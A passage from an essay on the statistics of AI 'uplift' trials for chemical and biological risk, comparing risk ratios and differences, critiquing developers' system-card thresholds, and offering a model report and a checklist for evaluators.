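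The analyst should calculate the ratio within each draw, not from the ends of separate intervals. For novices, dividing the highest plausible assisted risk (6.1%) by the lowest plausible baseline (0.43%) gives a ratio of 14. The correct upper limit is about 11, because the assisted risk is unlikely to be that high while the baseline is that low.

I would report a separate result for each scale rather than include the choice of scale in the random draws. If novices in deployment have a baseline of 0.6% instead of 1%, the gain is 2.3 points when stratum risk ratios carry over and 3.4 points when failure ratios do. Drawing between the two at random would give an average of about 2.9 points, which neither assumption predicts.

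### How developers state uplift

Few developers have published results that would allow this calculation. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table comparing seven AI companies, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu. It leaves out OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, presumably because the table covers only newer models.

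Anthropic described its trial in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. (Developers publish a system card when they release a model, to describe its abilities and risks.) Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

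| Group | Average grade | Difference from control | Uplift as Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53× |

In its threat analysis, Anthropic counted an uplift of 5× or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, as "significant additional risk", and an uplift of 2.8× or less as acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8×, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3.

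The fold-changes match the grades, but the upper threshold does not suit the trial. The control group averaged 25%, so even if everyone with Claude had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been only 4×, which is below the threshold. If "raw uplift" means the difference in grades, 0.8 was also impossible, because the largest possible difference was 75 points. If it means the assisted group's grade, an average of 80% would have met the threshold with an uplift of only 3.2×.

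The lower threshold, at least, could be crossed. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and about 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. Under these assumptions, the intervals exclude an uplift above 2.8× for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, which fits Anthropic's decisions.

A ratio of average grades also depends on how many easy points the rubric contains. Suppose everybody earned the same 10 of its 100 points. Removing those points would change grades of 63 and 25 out of 100 to 53 and 15 out of 90, which would raise the uplift from 2.5× to 3.5×, well past the limit. The difference would rise only from 38 to 42 percentage points. Anthropic also says that all participants had critical failures. If success means a plan without a critical failure, nobody succeeded in any group, so the risk difference is zero and the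 risk ratio is undefined.

Comparing the laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62 with Anthropic's 2.8 therefore does not show that the result is acceptable, because the first is a ratio of completion rates and the second is a limit for grades. Anthropic also calls text-based trials much weaker proxies for real-world scenarios, and says its best estimates of real-world uplift come from a probabilistic model.

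Later Anthropic cards have moved away from these figures. One later card's contents list a virology uplift trial for the next safety level, ASL-4, but no acquisition trial. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic calls the model's uplift of threat actors "limited", with some uncertainty. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines its thresholds in words. The lower threshold, CB-1, applies to a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and the higher, CB-2, to a model that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model between the two thresholds, again in words.

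The evidence behind these verdicts includes expert ratings of Mythos 5.1's uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating among biology experts was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. One chemistry expert gave it 0. In a separate exercise, teams of biologists and language-model specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. They were guessing, because no control group had measured the success rate without it. If that rate were zero, the risk ratio would be undefined.

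The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 measures the model's help in working days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its finding that graders thought people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. He asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. His complaint is fair, because outsiders can't check how close a model came to a threshold stated in words, though such a threshold lets experts weigh evidence that no single ratio captures.

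Anthropic's baseline has varied as well. The 2025 card measures success relative to "tools available in 2023". *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also from Anthropic, describes significant uplift as capabilities that a malicious actor could not find elsewhere. A rival's freely available model released after 2023 would be part of the second baseline but not the first.

Other published results have different gaps:

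| Result | Form in which it was published | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 study, 2024 | Difference in average grades | How many people succeeded |
| RAND's hacking trial for the UK AI Security Institute | Difference in completion rates, ratio of speeds | The completion rates themselves |
| Anthropic's acquisition trial | Ratio of average grades | Uplift on a pass-or-fail outcome |
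| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 expert ratings | Scale from 0 to 4 | Results without the model |
| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | Both rates, the difference and the ratio | Results for trained users |

Only the last of these results can be standardised from its published rates, and only for novices. Hong and colleagues also say there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. They cite sources including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund their trial.

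### How the same result can pass and fail

Suppose two developers have the same results from the three-stratum trial. The first will withhold any model that more than doubles the success rate, and the second will withhold any that adds more than 5 percentage points to it.

| | Trial | Deployment population |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 1.49 | 2.60 |
| Decision with a 2-fold limit | Release | Withhold |
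| Risk difference | 7.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Decision with a 5-point limit | Withhold | Release |

Standardisation reverses both decisions, in opposite directions. A 2-fold limit allows a gain as large as the baseline itself, which is 14.5 points in the trial but only 2.15 in deployment. For any ratio limit R and difference limit D, the two are equally strict at one baseline:

p0 = D / (R − 1)

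These two limits are equally strict at a baseline risk of 5%. The difference limit is stricter above that baseline, and the ratio limit is stricter below it. The trial's baseline was above 5% and the deployment population's is below it, so each developer reaches a different conclusion for the deployment population than it did for the trial.

The intervals make the decisions less clear than they appear in the table. In deployment, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 85%, and the chance that the true difference exceeds 5 points is about 5%. The second developer needs to decide in advance whether a 5% chance is small enough. If it requires the whole 95% interval to be below the 5-point limit, it has to withhold the model, because the interval reaches 5.3 points.

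### Ratio limits and absolute limits

The strongest argument for a ratio limit is that a trial usually covers only part of the path to harm. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. These steps shrink the gain in percentage points but not the ratio, as in the earlier example where only 5% of people could get the equipment. Evaluators can therefore apply a ratio limit to one stage without knowing how hard the others are, as long as the model doesn't help with the others and success at one stage doesn't predict success at another.

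A ratio limit also suits a regulator who considers the existing risk tolerable and wants to keep it from multiplying. But by that measure, a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 is worse than a rise from 20% to 35%. If equal numbers of people attempt the two tasks and each success does the same harm, the second rise adds 7,500 times as much harm as the first.

An absolute limit avoids this, but the harm from a 5-point gain also depends on how many people try, so the limit should be a number of successes or an amount of expected harm. This requires estimates of how many people will try and how often they would succeed without the model, and those estimates are often poor. A limit in percentage points on a trial task cannot replace them, because it will block models that help with an easy early stage and pass models that help slightly with a rare but decisive stage.

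The type of limit also determines how large a trial must be. Suppose a model has no effect, and the developer wants an 80% chance that the 95% interval falls entirely below the limit.

| Baseline risk | People per arm for a 5-point limit | People per arm for a 2-fold limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 150 | about 3,200 |
| 6.6% | about 390 | about 460 |
| 30% | about 1,300 | about 80 |

When novices attempt a hard task, it is almost impossible to show that a model stays within a 2-fold limit. A developer who relies on such a limit will have to accept a point estimate, withhold harmless models or move to an easier task, where doubling the success rate means something different.

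Some developers might require a model to meet both an absolute limit and a ratio limit. In the example, this rule would withhold the model whether they used the trial's mix of users or the deployment population's. The rule is cautious, but it still has the weakness of ratio limits when baselines are tiny. I think an absolute limit for a named population is a better basis for a release decision. Developers can use ratios to apply the trial result to that population where the mechanism supports it. If nobody can estimate the number of attempts to within a factor of ten, a ratio limit may still be more practical.

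### Why a report should give both scales

The scale used to report a result changes what readers conclude from the same data. Colnet and colleagues cite two studies (Naylor et al., 1992; Forrow et al., 1992) in which the scale influenced how likely physicians were to prescribe a treatment. They also cite work by Moynihan and colleagues (2000) on newspapers, which mostly report effects in relative terms and so make them seem more sensational.

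Their blood-pressure example shows how differently the same result can be presented. Treatment cut the risk of stroke by 40%, or by 4.5 percentage points. It prevented one stroke for every 22 people treated, and it raised the chance of avoiding a stroke by 5%. These studies concern doctors and newspapers. Officials reading a system card might be less easily swayed, but I see no reason to assume they would be.

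CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, recommends giving both absolute and relative effects for binary outcomes. Hong and colleagues say their trial meets the 2025 version, and their results table gives a difference and a ratio for every task. Reporting both prevents a developer from publishing only the more reassuring one. However, it doesn't make either figure apply to another population, so an uplift report also needs the counts for each stratum and the standardised result.

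### A completed report

This example uses the three-stratum trial. The developer expects 200 people to attempt the task in the year after release. Before the trial, it set a limit of 10 extra successes, or 5 percentage points.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | 200 expected attempters: 95% novices, 4.5% trained users, 0.5% specialists |
| Comparison | The model with safeguards off, plus the internet, against the internet without AI |
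| Outcome | Completing the whole task within eight weeks, with a pass mark fixed in advance |
| Successes without and with the model | Novices 5 and 20 of 500; trained users 80 and 128 of 400; specialists 60 and 68 of 100 |
| Result in the trial | 14.5% and 21.6%; difference 7.1 points (about 4 to 10); ratio 1.49 (1.3 to 1.8) |
| Result in the population | 2.15% and 5.58%; difference 3.4 points (1.6 to 5.3); ratio 2.60 (1.6 to 4.2) |
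| Extra successes | About 7 (3 to 11) |
| Main assumption | People in each stratum succeed as often in deployment as in the trial, with and without the model |
| If novices' baseline is really 0.6% | Difference of 2.3 points with constant risk ratios, 3.4 with constant failure ratios |
| Not included | New attempters drawn in by the model; other AI models as the alternative; the effect of safeguards |
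| Comparison with the limit | The estimate is below 10, but the interval is not; about a 5% chance of exceeding the limit |

New attempters could overturn the result. If the model attracted another 100 people with the same mix of skills, their assisted risk of 5.58% would add between 5 and 6 successes, raising the total from about 7 to more than 12.

### Checking someone else's report

- Look for the number of people and successes in each arm.
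- Divide the two success rates. If the answer differs from the published ratio, the published figure may be an odds ratio or an estimate from a statistical model.
- Check whether the outcome is a success rate or an average grade. For grades, look for the share of people who passed.
- Divide 1 by the control arm's success rate (or average grade, as a share of full marks). This is the highest ratio the trial could have produced, and a threshold above it could never have been crossed.
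- Compare the control arm's tools with what people could use on the day of release, including other AI models.
- Compare the participants with the likely attempters, and look for groups that the trial left out.
- Compare the unfavourable end of the interval with the limit, even if the result is not significant.
- Convert the limit to the other scale at both the trial's baseline and the deployment baseline. If the decision changes, the report should justify its choice of scale.
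- Find out when the developer chose the limit, the scale and the pass mark. If it chose any of them after seeing the results, recalculate the decision with the alternatives.
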